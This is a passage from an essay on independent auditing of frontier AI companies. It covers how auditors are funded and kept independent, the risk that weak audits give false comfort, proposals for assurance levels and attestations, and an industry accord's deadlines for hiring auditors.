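The source of an auditor's funding may matter more than the amount. AVERI took no payment for its pilot and refuses cash from frontier AI companies, though it accepts computing credits from several of them. MINT Research reports that Brundage has suggested a shared industry fund, or a rule that lets companies pay auditors but not choose them. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body that would accredit evaluators, fund them and protect their independence. These approaches would reduce an assessor's need to please a particular company, but someone would still have to persuade the companies to contribute.

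### False comfort

A bad system of outside checks could be worse than none if it led people to trust a dangerous company. The Center for Democracy and Technology warns that a poorly built system could overlook the most consequential risks or "do more to protect AI companies than people". Homewood and colleagues add that employees may hide problems from reviewers because they fear retaliation or want to protect the value of their shares. Private interviews and whistleblower protections would help, but staff with a lot to lose might still keep quiet.

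Brundage and colleagues propose that every report state its assurance level, exclusions and assumptions. They would also have auditors attest that the company's public summary is fair, and would create an independent body to inspect the auditors. Readers need the information in these reports, but a company could still advertise that it "passed an audit" without mentioning that the audit was at AAL-1. Requiring auditors to attest that advertisements are fair would mostly solve this problem.

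The September accord may soon provide a large test of these ideas. Each company has agreed to hire an external auditor, form an internal safety monitoring team and announce a plan for technical controls by 31 December, according to Stan. The companies have until 31 January to put minimum internal standards for those controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before there are any standards to audit the companies against. Hiring early could still be useful if the auditors insist on standards they can check but don't write the standards themselves.
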